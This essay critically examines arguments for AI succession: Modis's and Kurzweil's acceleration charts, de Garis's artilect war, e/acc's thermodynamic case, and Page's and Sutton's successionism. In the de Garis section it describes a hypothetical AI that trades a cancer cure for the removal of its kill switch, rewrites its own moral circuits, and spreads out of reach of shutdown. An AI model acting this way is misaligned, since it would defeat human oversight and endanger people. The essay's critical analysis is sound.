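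The chart's straight line gives no reason to expect a climax in our own century, even if the acceleration is real. If someone had drawn the chart in the year 560, using only the milestones Modis dates before then, Greek democracy would have been 997 years old, writing 3,467 and the first cities 9,560. The gap between writing and Greek democracy would have been 0.71 of writing's age, and the gap between the first cities and writing 0.64 of the cities' age, so the points would also have been close to a straight line, leading up to the sixth century.

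Some of the acceleration is surely real. Technology changed more between 1900 and 2000 than in any century of the Stone Age, and biased memory can't explain that. But the chart can't show how much faster change has become, and it gives little support to the claim that cells, brains and computers are all part of one accelerating process.

### Modis changes the forecast

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his own milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all the milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is a constant divided by the gap that follows it.

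Modis fitted an exponential curve and a bell-shaped curve to these values. Both matched the past about equally well, except that the exponential overestimated the most recent value. The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis counted none. The bell-shaped curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078, and he concluded that change was at its peak and would soon slow down.

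Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, has since added the arrival of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, and expects the next around 2050. AI arrived ten years earlier than the bell-shaped curve had predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential curve had predicted. On Modis's dates the last three gaps are 50, 45 and 28 years, so the milestones are still getting closer together, and the slowdown is entirely in the future part of the bell-shaped curve.

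Modis raised the problem of memory himself in a 2012 book chapter, which his new paper quotes. He recalled being told that he should have included Facebook, and wondered whether anyone would know what it was in a thousand years. He thought fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern. He now replies that a handful of supremely important events would be remembered anyway. That seems true of fire, but an equally important change in how people spoke or lived together 300,000 years ago might have left no trace. He also took 25 of his new milestones from ChatGPT, then checked and edited them, but a chatbot trained on human writing would inherit whatever bias that writing has.

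Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* keeps the six epochs and the date of 2045, and places humanity in the fourth epoch, close to the fifth. But its introduction relies on a different chart, which shows how much computing a dollar has bought since 1939. This is much better evidence because prices don't depend on anyone's choice of which events are important. However, the chart covers less than a century and only one kind of technology, so it can support predictions about computers but doesn't show that the universe has been developing in a particular direction.

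It also raises a problem for part of his law. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, but on Kurzweil's figures the growth has not sped up. In 2005 he put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to shorten, and he now gives it as sixteen months.

### What Kurzweil predicts and what he values

Kurzweil forecasts that intelligence will spread until "the entire universe will become saturated with our intelligence". He says in his 2001 essay that words such as "destiny" are "observations about the end result, not the basis for these predictions". He bases the predictions on economics. At his speech recognition company, each more intelligent version of the software sold better than the last, and customers wouldn't take a version two generations old even for free. He thinks stopping this process would require repealing capitalism.

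That is a reason to expect more intelligent machines, but not to welcome them, since competition also produces things people don't want, such as spam. Kurzweil makes the value claim separately in the same essay, where he writes that "the purpose of life–and of our lives–is to evolve". Two years later, a reporter for the magazine What Is Enlightenment? asked him whether expanding intelligence was an end in itself. In *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003), he answers that we will eventually saturate our part of the universe with intelligence, and adds, rather tentatively, "I suppose you could say that's an end in itself".

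Kurzweil gives a better reason when he says that evolution leads to more knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, which most people already value. He points out that people have traditionally credited God with unlimited amounts of each, so evolution would be moving towards God without ever arriving. But his charts plot the time between events and the price of computing. Neither measures beauty or love, and a universe could gain a lot of computing power without having much of either.

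## De Garis: the Cosmists and their opponents

Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, thinks humanity will have to choose between people and machines and will go to war over the choice. Kurzweil, who argued with him about this in a BBC programme, hopes that people will merge with their machines and never have to choose.

De Garis trained in mathematics and theoretical physics, and spent most of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) he described machines that could redesign themselves until they were far beyond human understanding. He called them artilects, short for "artificial intellects". He developed the idea in *The Artilect War*, a 2001 manuscript published as a book in 2005, and summarised it in a 2008 conference paper with the same title. Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006) compared the book to the premise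 of a summer blockbuster. De Garis asked the philosopher Peter Singer to write about "artilect ethics". Singer replied that he couldn't decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time".

De Garis expects people to split into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects and accept the risk that artilects will wipe out humanity. Terrans, named after the Latin word for earth, want to stop the Cosmists, by killing them if necessary. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

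The Cyborgs, who don't appear in the 1990 article, hold something close to Kurzweil's view. They hope to prevent the conflict by turning everyone into an artilect. De Garis calls this naive, because people would not all convert at the same speed and many would refuse. He also imagines a mother who has a grain of advanced circuitry put into her baby's brain. The child looks the same, but only about a trillionth of its thinking is still human. Kurzweil would call the child human, but De Garis says the mother has in effect killed her baby, and that Terrans would see the child as an "artilect in human disguise".

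### Reasons and predictions

The 2008 paper gives six arguments for Cosmism, but only half of them are reasons to want artilects.

De Garis considers the "big picture" argument the most powerful. People live for about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars. Artilects could travel through it, understand it and reshape it, and he calls human concerns "pathetic" by comparison. The argument works better as a claim that understanding the universe is one of the most worthwhile things anyone can do, and that artilects would do much more of it. It fails as a point about size, because even an artilect as big as an asteroid would be negligible beside a galaxy, and if the universe is indifferent to humans, it is indifferent to artilects too.

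However, de Garis also thinks it almost certain that countless other civilisations have already built artilects. If so, those artilects are exploring the universe without our help, and little would be lost if Earth built none. De Garis calls that outcome a "cosmic tragedy", but the phrase fits better with Kurzweil's view that humans are probably the only intelligent species so far.

De Garis also presents Cosmism as a religion for scientists. He feels religious awe but can't believe in traditional gods, and he could feel that awe toward artilects. That explains why he finds the project so attractive, but it doesn't give people who don't share the feeling a reason to accept the danger.

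De Garis argues from an evolutionary trend for building godlike machines, which he calls artilects. He holds that they are the next step in evolution and that it is humanity's "destiny" to be the stepping stone. In 1990 he suggested that people might even have a moral duty to start this next phase, and that refusing could be a crime on a cosmic scale. The step from trend to duty depends on the premise that higher beings ought to exist, which he supports mainly by describing how magnificent they would be.

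The other three arguments are mostly predictions. Curiosity is in our genes, so people will build artilects because they can. Household robots, teaching machines and artificial companions will become the world's largest industry, and millions of people will depend on it for their living. The United States and China will each be afraid to let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. De Garis calls the economic and military arguments "passive", since these pressures will operate whether or not anyone argues for Cosmism. A Terran could believe all three predictions and conclude that Terrans should start organising soon.

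### The arithmetic of artilects

De Garis bases his claim that artilects would be godlike on a comparison of processing rates, measured in bit operations per second:

- **A human brain:** 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 connections that carry up to 10 bits a second, give 10^16.
- **A hand-held artilect:** about 10^24 atoms, each storing one bit and switching every femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), give 10^39, which he rounds up to 10^40.
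- **An artilect the size of an asteroid:** 10^52.

By de Garis's estimates, the hand-held artilect would be 10^24 times as fast as a brain and the asteroid 10^36 times as fast. The asteroid figure is very rough, and in 2001 he put it at 10^55.

Heat is an obvious obstacle. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. If the hand-held artilect erased 10^40 bits a second, it would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knows that such a device would explode, so he relies on reversible computing, which erases no bits and so in principle needn't produce this heat. But known designs for reversible circuits save energy largely by switching slowly, and his atoms have to switch a quadrillion times a second.

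Even if the hardware worked, intelligence would take more than a high processing rate. De Garis admits this in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), where he calls speed and size prerequisites. He expects neuroscientists to supply the rest by working out how the brain's circuits produce thought. But even with a good design, 10^24 times the speed needn't mean 10^24 times the intelligence. In chess, for example, a typical position allows about 35 moves, so a program that checks every possible sequence does about 35 times as much work for each extra move it looks ahead. With 10^24 times the speed, it could look only about fifteen moves further ahead, counting both players' moves. A cleverer program would gain more, but nobody could calculate how much from the processing rate.

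The step from intelligence to worth is even harder to justify. In the same essay, de Garis writes that the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. That is 10^36, the same as his ratio for the asteroid, so he seems to be measuring worth by processing rate. The fastest supercomputers now do more than 10^18 calculations a second. By that measure, each would be worth at least a hundred people, but nobody would let a hundred people die to save a supercomputer.

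To defend the figure, a Cosmist would need to show that an artilect would be conscious, or that intelligence has value without consciousness. De Garis argues that conscious machines must be possible because nature has already produced conscious beings out of molecules. That is a fair argument, but it doesn't show that any particular artilect would be conscious. The Cosmist would also have to explain why worth should grow in proportion to intelligence, when hardly anyone thinks a clever person's life is worth more than a slow person's. Even if an artilect had enormous worth, it wouldn't follow that creating one could make up for killing people who already exist.

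De Garis has a better argument, which doesn't use numbers. He imagines an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. Plants, animals and Beethoven would never have existed. Most people would call this a terrible loss, even though the rise of larger creatures was bad for many bacteria. De Garis thinks that refusing to build artilects would be a similar loss.

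The story makes it plausible that beings far beyond us could be worth creating. But bacteria almost certainly feel nothing, so dying does not harm them in any way that matters morally, and they still exist in huge numbers. Humans do feel, and extinction would leave none alive. De Garis also says that people are too stupid to recognise the artilects' equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth. If so, we have little reason to be confident that it would be worth dying for.

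### The Terran case

De Garis tries to argue just as hard for the Terrans. Their main fear is that artilects will come to see people as pests. People swat mosquitoes without a thought, although a mosquito is more intricate than anything humans had built when he was writing. An artilect might care as little about us, and nobody can calculate how likely that is.

His Terrans therefore accept only a risk of zero, which is stricter than their position requires. A Terran could tolerate small risks in general and still oppose this one, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as in the Second World War, without counting everyone who would never be born.

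De Garis's own work gives the Terrans a specific reason to expect surprises. He builds circuits by what he calls evolutionary engineering. A computer generates random circuits, scores how well each performs a task, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this many times. The resulting circuits can be more complex than any engineer could design, but the builder usually knows only how well they score, not how they work. Good scores in the factory don't show how an artilect will behave elsewhere, and testing a sufficiently clever one could itself be dangerous.

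Artilects that alter themselves would be even less predictable. De Garis pointed out in 1990 that a machine needs some standard for deciding whether a change is an improvement, but has no higher standard by which to judge that one. He thinks survival may be the only test left, as it was for Moravec's Exes. An artilect's "moral circuits" could then change until the artilect no longer cared about people. He doesn't expect a kill switch to help for long, since a clever artilect could offer someone a cure for cancer in return for removing it, and an artilect spread across the world's computers would be too costly to switch off.

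The Terrans also object that Cosmists would risk other people's lives. Unlike a mountaineer, who risks only his own life, Cosmists would build artilects that could kill billions of people who never agreed to the experiment. This objection is powerful, and it applies even if Cosmists are right about how valuable artilects would be. In 1990 de Garis suggested sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects there and face the consequences, but he recognized that the artilects could come back.

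Other parts of the Terran case are weaker. De Garis describes an instinctive horror of alien minds. He admits this horror is partly irrational and compares it to the suspicion between races. It would be a reason to expect conflict, but it isn't evidence that artilects are dangerous.

The Terrans' plan to kill the Cosmists is much harder to defend. De Garis compares it to shooting a burglar who has started killing your family. But self-defence justifies killing only when the threat is immediate and nothing milder would work. A government could arrest a scientist who is years away from building an artilect, or cut off access to the necessary equipment. De Garis replies that a ban might require a police state if people could build artilects in their basements, but even a police state would be milder than his Terrans' plan to kill millions of people.

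### The war and the votes

The war happens because Terrans have to strike before artilects exist, since afterwards they would lose. Cosmists can work this out too, so they arm themselves, which makes the Terrans more afraid. In one of de Garis's scenarios, a few hundred Cosmists set up a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company, and develop weapons to use against the Earth if the Terrans discover the colony. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noticed the resemblance to Moravec, whose machines also leave for space.

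De Garis expects the war to kill billions, which he calls "gigadeath". He gets this figure by extending a chart of deaths in major wars: one million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Deaths rose 50- to 100-fold in about 130 years, and another rise of that size would give between 2.5 and 10 billion. But three wars are very little evidence for a trend, and he chose them himself. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people in the mid-19th century, would not fit the trend, and no war since 1945 has come close to continuing it.

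De Garis's evidence that people will divide so bitterly comes from his lectures. He usually ended them by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe us out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the votes split roughly 50/50, ranging from 40/60 to 60/40.

These votes show very little about the public. The voters had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines and had just heard an enthusiast describe them. The question didn't specify how large the risk was, so someone who voted yes may have imagined a much smaller risk than someone who voted no. De Garis himself worried that people were voting almost at random. He reports splits between 40/60 and 60/40, and an audience of 100 people tossing coins would land in that range about 96% of the time.

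De Garis tried making the Terran arguments more vivid, but the votes stayed close to even. He then decided that individuals were themselves divided, because many people told him they felt torn. That may well be true, but people who feel torn seem unlikely to fight a war of extermination. He also predicts that most people will side with the Terrans once the danger seems real, so he doesn't expect the even split to last.

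### A Cosmist who warns against Cosmism

De Garis is torn as well. "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," he writes in the manuscript, and elsewhere he says that human extinction would be a smaller tragedy than never building artilects. Yet the Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he describes a recurring nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants. He would like to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain, not the "father of gigadeath".

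For about ten years de Garis presented both sides without choosing, until friends called him a hypocrite. He then chose Cosmism, but kept warning the public so that people could stop the Cosmists if they wanted to. These positions can be consistent, because someone can think an outcome would be best and also think he has no right to impose it on everyone else.

De Garis's reason for continuing his own research is less convincing. He says stopping now would be premature because dangerous artilects are decades away and simpler artificial brains will do a lot of good first. But he also predicts that by the time the danger is obvious, the industry will be so large and so important to the military that stopping it will be almost impossible. If he is right about that, waiting takes away much of the choice he wants to give people.

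### How the forecasts turned out

De Garis's hardware forecasts have been too optimistic. He expected computers to store one bit on each atom by about 2020. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but they needed a laboratory microscope and extreme cold, and ordinary memory still uses many thousands of atoms per bit. He also expected molecule-sized robots to be well established by about 2020, but they don't exist yet. In 1993 he promised an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. In 2001 his machine could handle 75 million, and he admitted that he still had no working brain to show.

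De Garis's economic forecasts from 2001 are inconsistent. In the manuscript he expected artificial brains to be worth about a trillion dollars a year within twenty years. In his essay of the same year he put the market at hundreds of trillions within ten to twenty years, several times the size of the world economy in 2021.

His predictions about how people would use the machines and react to them were more accurate. He predicted computers that hold conversations, tutor individual students and keep lonely people company, and he expected rivalry between the United States and China to drive military research. He thought that within a few years everyone would be thinking about whether to build artilects, which was much too early. But he also expected the question to become a serious public issue before his death, which he expected in the 2030s or 2040s, and it has. According to a Lifeboat Foundation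 summary, he was still warning of an artilect war in a later interview.

De Garis was wrong that evolutionary engineering was the only practical way to build something as complex as a brain. Developers now improve neural networks mainly by calculating which small adjustments will reduce their errors, rather than by random mutation. But they understand only part of how the finished networks work, so the Terrans' argument from unpredictability still applies.

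## Effective accelerationism: following the direction of thermodynamics

De Garis wanted artilects because he found them magnificent, whereas the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) appeal to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They argue that physics favours ever larger and more intelligent civilisations, and that people should help bring them about as fast as possible.

The movement began in May 2022 among a few pseudonymous Twitter users, the best known of whom was Beff Jezos. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who, according to Fortune (2023), used to work on quantum computing at Google. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he explains that he opened the Beff Jezos account because guarding his speech had begun to restrict his thoughts. He now runs Extropic, which designs energy-efficient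 AI chips.

The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, whose followers try to do the most good they can and often worry that AI could wipe out humanity. *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan among those who took an interest in e/acc.

The word "accelerationism" predates effective accelerationism. The English philosopher Nick Land argued in the 1990s that capitalism has its own momentum, is remaking society and will eventually leave humans behind. Mind Matters (2026) reports that Land considers capitalism uniquely suited to help bring about "the human species' extinction". Verdon took from Land the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and the phrase "technocapital singularity" for the point that runaway growth is heading towards. He is much more optimistic than Land about what the process will do for people.

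### From heat to a duty

Verdon, writing as Beff, set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with another founder, known as bayeslord. The notes are a loose list of points, but their main argument has six steps.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Matter driven by a source of energy rearranges itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Futures in which this happens are exponentially more likely. | Physics |
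| 2. Life copies itself because more copies use up free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of step 1. | Biology |
| 3. Intelligence is a quicker form of the same adaptation, because it lets living things spot patterns that lead to resources. | Biology |
| 4. Companies and states compete like organisms. Markets send resources to those that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is a form of intelligence. | Economics |
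| 5. The universe therefore favours bigger and smarter civilisations that use more energy. | Physics, extended to human history |
| 6. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. | Value |

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. At a constant temperature *T*, it equals *U* − *TS*, where *U* is the system's total energy and *S* is its entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements the system could be in. A charged battery has plenty of free energy. Once it has run down and warmed the room slightly, the energy still exists, but little of it can do work. Verdon points out that a person turns free energy into heat far faster than a rock of the same mass.

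The first step comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that this process, which he called dissipative adaptation, happens under some conditions. Verdon treats it as a general law. The second step also goes further than ordinary biology. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and sometimes that means using less energy. Cave fish have lost their eyes, probably in part because eyes use a lot of energy. Verdon could reply that when each fish needs less food, more fish can survive, so the population as a whole may use just as much energy.

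The economic step is partly right, since prices do steer resources towards things people will pay for. But rich people can pay more, so a market gives their wishes more weight. Verdon accepts this, and Fortune quotes him defending billionaires as "kind of proof-of-stake voting", after a system in which people who own more of a cryptocurrency have more say in running it. Thermodynamics also doesn't favour capitalism over other economic systems. Soviet factories, which were notorious for wasting energy, turned free energy into entropy too.

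The last step is a value claim, which physics can't establish. In a comment under the essay, a reader imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that the nutrients in her body should feed younger living things. Even if everything the doctor says about nutrients is true, she would still want the treatment.

Verdon also wavers over whether the outcome depends on us. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the universe is "biased towards certain futures", and in a 2026 interview on Manifold, another podcast, he said that nobody has the power to stop progress. If that is true, progress doesn't need a movement to promote it. His answer is "hyperstition", a term from Land's circle for a belief that helps to make itself true. He thinks optimists bring about a good future by expecting it, and people obsessed with AI doom make it more likely. But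 if people's expectations can change the outcome in this way, physics doesn't guarantee a good future.

### Energy as the measure of progress

Verdon wants to judge civilisations by the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised in 1964 to rank them by whether they command the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. In Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation that uses *P* watts scores (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, which gives 0.73, and using ten times as much would add 0.1. On Manifold, Verdon advised a young scientist to find whatever work would do most to raise humanity's score.

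He prefers this measure to happiness because he thinks pursuing happiness leads to slot machines, drugs and addictive videos. He sees pleasure and pain as only the body's rough estimates of whether it, or its genes and ideas, will survive. He would rather aim at survival directly, and he argues that whatever survives does so by capturing free energy.

The worry about slot machines is reasonable, and many people who care about happiness share it. But pain matters for more than what it signals. Withholding morphine from a dying patient would be cruel, even though the drug does nothing to help the patient survive. Survival and energy use don't always go together, either. Bacterial spores can last for centuries on almost no energy, while a forest fire uses up free energy very quickly and then goes out.

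Verdon's own work suggests that he mainly values total intelligence rather than energy use. He hopes his chips will deliver 10,000 times as much intelligence per watt. If everyone switched to them and energy use stayed the same, civilisation would have far more intelligence but the same Kardashev score. In the Manifold interview, he multiplies energy use by intelligence per watt and calls the resulting total intelligence "the ultimate good". That is close to what Kurzweil values, and a person can value it without any theory about entropy. Verdon might answer that more efficient chips will eventually lead people to use more energy, but he would still have to say whether he prefers more intelligence or more energy use when he can't have both.

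Thermodynamics also doesn't clearly support going as fast as possible. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) uses it to argue for a middle course, on the grounds that stagnation would be fatal but so would always running close to the planet's physical limits. According to the paper, a civilisation near those limits would have to base its safety margins on past events and have little to spare for an unprecedented shock.

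### Fisher's theorem

The *Notes* also borrow an argument from genetics. Verdon writes that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. He concludes that societies should keep as much variety as possible, and that heavy regulation slows progress by suppressing that variety. On Manifold, he summarized the argument as "the more you F around, the more you find out".

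The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published the theorem in 1930. It states that natural selection increases mean fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. Fitness here means success in leaving offspring. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from the separate effects of genes, which parents pass on reliably. It excludes variation due to luck, surroundings, or particular combinations of genes that sexual reproduction breaks up.

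Suppose a field contains equal numbers of two types of plant, which reproduce by cloning. One type leaves one surviving offspring per plant and the other leaves three, so the mean is two. Relative to that mean, their fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. Each is 0.5 away from the average of 1, so the variance, which is the average of the squared distances, is 0.25. In the next generation, three-quarters of the plants are of the fitter type, and the mean number of offspring has risen from 2 to 2.5. This is the 25% rise that the theorem predicts.

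| Generation | Share of the better type | Mean offspring | Variance in relative fitness | Rise in the mean by the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 2.0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Second | 75% | 2.5 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Third | 90% | 2.8 | 0.046 | 4.6% |

Verdon is right that selection needs variety. If every plant left two offspring, nothing would improve. But the table also shows that selection uses up variety. Something similar happens in industries where a few winners buy or bankrupt everyone else. In those industries, a regulator who blocks mergers may preserve more variety than a free market would.

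The theorem applies only to differences that offspring inherit. If the better plants had just been growing in richer soil, their success would not improve the next generation. Companies often succeed through luck or timing, and they have no offspring in the ordinary sense, although rivals can copy them. The theorem also covers only the change due to selection, which other changes can cancel out. Trees that grow taller than their neighbours get more light, but when all of them grow taller, the forest gets no more light than before. Companies that try to outspend one another on advertising can end up in much the same position.

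Something can also be fit without being good for anyone. A factory that saves money by dumping its waste in a river may outgrow a cleaner competitor. Whether the cleaner factory succeeds depends partly on the market's rules, and Fisher's theorem gives no basis for choosing those rules.

Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, suggested to Verdon that cautious people would welcome as much variety as possible, as long as the risk of disaster for humans stayed very low. Verdon replied that this trade is impossible because disruptive innovations come from the same rare, extreme events as disasters. But societies routinely make similar trades. For example, drug companies test thousands of compounds, and clinical trials keep most of the dangerous ones away from the public.

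Verdon uses "variance" to mean two things. Fisher's theorem is about differences between many competitors that exist side by side, where some fail and the rest carry on. Verdon's opponents are worried about uncertainty over what will happen to everyone at once, where a failure could leave no survivors for selection to act on.

### Distrust of central control

Verdon's political arguments are better than his physics, and they don't depend on it. In the *Notes* he argues that officials see only part of what is going on, that their models of society are too simple, and that anyone who corrupts the centre of a hierarchy controls all of it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about scattered knowledge in 1945. On Manifold, Verdon argues that a government that wanted to stop everyone from building dangerous AI would need to watch every computer, and that so much power would attract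 the people least fit to have it. He therefore favours open-source AI and, as the title of Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) suggests, a right to own AI hardware modelled on the American right to bear arms.

Someone who wanted humans to run the world forever could agree with all of that. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes a position of this kind in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He is also enthusiastic about technology, but he argues that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that chasing profit won't automatically lead it in the right direction. He proposes an alternative called d/acc, a more careful form of acceleration meant to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control.

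The argument from scattered knowledge works best against officials who try to plan a whole economy. Banning one dangerous thing takes much less knowledge, and governments didn't need a model of society to remove lead from petrol. A race to build AI could also concentrate power by itself. Verdon says the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities between one company or country and the rest, but that gap may widen as the leader moves faster.

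These arguments also fit badly with measuring progress in watts. Verdon says he would rather die than let a world government use a single AI to manufacture the public's consent, and adds that such a government would hold back progress. But if it built more power stations than a free world would, it would score higher on the Kardashev scale, and it's hard to believe that Verdon would then prefer it.

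### What adherents say about replacing humans

According to the *Notes*, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon contrasts this with transhumanism, which aims to improve humans, and calls himself a post-humanist. He thinks intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. He compares fear of successors to a species' fear of its own evolutionary forks, and he expects conscious machines to outcompete unconscious "zombies". In a post that Reason quotes, he wrote: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a blunter statement from an e/acc website: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure."

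Having no allegiance to humans is different from wanting them gone. By 2026 Verdon was hoping for a "symbiotic outcome" in which people and machines look after each other's interests. He expects some people to redesign their genes, others to merge with machines, and some machines to have no ties to humans. He would upload himself, and he says he is at peace with all these paths. But he predicts that humans who stay as they are will gradually become less fit and die out.

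This makes his slogan, "accelerate or die", less reassuring than it sounds. Verdon means that people who hold back will lose to people who don't, which is often true of companies. But the slogan's promise of survival applies only to what he calls "bits of information", meaning genes and ideas, and a father who wants his grandchildren to live may not care much whether his ideas survive.

Many followers have more ordinary goals. The New Atlantis quotes one who tells people to build "a family, a startup, a spaceship" for those who come next. The magazine attributes much of e/acc's appeal to weariness with criticism of the tech industry. It also reports that Verdon and bayeslord have repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, as long as the agenda isn't driven by fear. Torres writes in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that accelerationists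 think the risk of AI destroying humanity is very low or nonexistent. Someone who believes this can support faster AI without deciding whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity.

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes "extinctionist accelerationists" as seeming insane, but treats their arguments as too strong to dismiss easily. It aims to answer them without giving up human agency.

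### The movement in 2026

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the slow death of the accelerationist*, describes the movement as mostly dead by 2026. It argues that believing in AI stopped making anyone special once everybody agreed that AI mattered, and that people had come to associate the technology with job worries and mediocre apps. A commenter suggests that e/acc faded because it got the unregulated tech sector it wanted. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* is less triumphant ("decel" is the movement's insult for people who want to slow down). Verdon thinks his side won, "at least for now", and he is still arguing for it. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he and Buterin debate whether anyone can or should steer AI.

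Verdon told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation, one of his main positions, but now thinks some balance with central authority is important. He argues that because so little information reaches the top of a society, those at the top should set only a few broad rules, as a central bank sets an interest rate. He can imagine regulating AI this way, but he dislikes every current proposal and wants no AI regulation for now.

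Verdon still plans to publish a more careful version of the physics framework, with colleagues of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who has a well-known theory about free energy. Friston's free energy is a statistical measure of how badly an organism's model of the world fits what it senses, and organisms try to keep it low. The free energy in the *Notes* is a store of usable energy, and e/acc supporters want civilisation to capture as much of it as possible. Verdon thinks the two are connected, but a result about one wouldn't automatically apply to the other.

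## Those who argue for an AI successor today

Some of the people who have done most to shape AI hold views close to Verdon's. Larry Page co-founded Google, Richard Sutton helped invent one of the field's main methods, and Elon Musk runs an AI company. All three have described AI as a step in a process much larger than human history, though Musk dreaded AI for years.

### Page and digital life

Page has said little about this in public. The fullest account comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page and Musk argue about it at a party and recounted it in *Life 3.0* (2017). In Tegmark's telling, Page considered digital life "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution". He wanted life to spread through the galaxy and thought it could do so only in digital form. He was almost certain that the result would be good, as long as people didn't try to stop or enslave digital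 minds. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of "speciesism", a prejudice in favour of his own species.

Page is probably right about space travel. A human crew would need air, food and shielding for a voyage of thousands of years, and a computer would need much less. That is a reason to send machines to other stars, but it has no bearing on who should run the Earth. His confidence that the result would be good is harder to defend. Musk kept asking him why he was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Freedom can't be the answer, because what a free mind does depends on what it wants.

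### Sutton's four steps

Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. He shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for that work. In July 2023 he gave a talk called *AI Succession* at a conference in Shanghai. He accepted that AIs might displace people from existence, and argued that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

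He explained why he thinks it inevitable in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as Patel's *Richard Sutton*. The argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
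4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or AI-augmented humans will replace humanity. He adds that this could turn out well or badly.

The first step is true, but people can stop some things without a world government. Countries that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. The most advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, which rely on machines from a single Dutch company, so a few governments acting together could slow AI development everywhere. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues that stopping the race is entirely possible and that business interests are the obstacle.

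Sutton's best reply is that a ban has to hold every year, because succession only has to happen once. If a ban had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. With a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 90% chance. Any fixed annual risk makes failure nearly certain over a long enough time. But the risk could fall if people got better at enforcing the ban or at controlling the machines.

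The second and third steps look more plausible than they did in 2023. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced insiders that superintelligence is imminent. If they are right, the second step may be unnecessary, because companies are approaching superintelligence without working out how intelligence works.

The fourth step is the least secure. It fits the history of species, since humans now control where chimpanzees can live, but it fits individual people badly, since many brilliant physicists take orders from politicians who couldn't understand their work. To gain power, a being has to want it or have others hand it over, and what an AI wants depends partly on how people train it. Sutton could answer that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI with its own goals would probably seek some, and that even an obedient AI gains influence as people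 delegate more to it. These are good reasons to expect a strong tendency for more intelligent beings to gain power, but Sutton's argument requires that they certainly will. If each of his four steps were 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be only about 66%.

Sutton's conclusion is also broader than it sounds, because he counts augmented humans as successors. He would be right even if everyone now alive went on living with a computer in their head. Kurzweil would be delighted with that future, and so might many people who are horrified by successionism.

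Sutton also offers a shorter history of the universe than Kurzweil's, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can make an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it much faster. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting the shift to designed beings.

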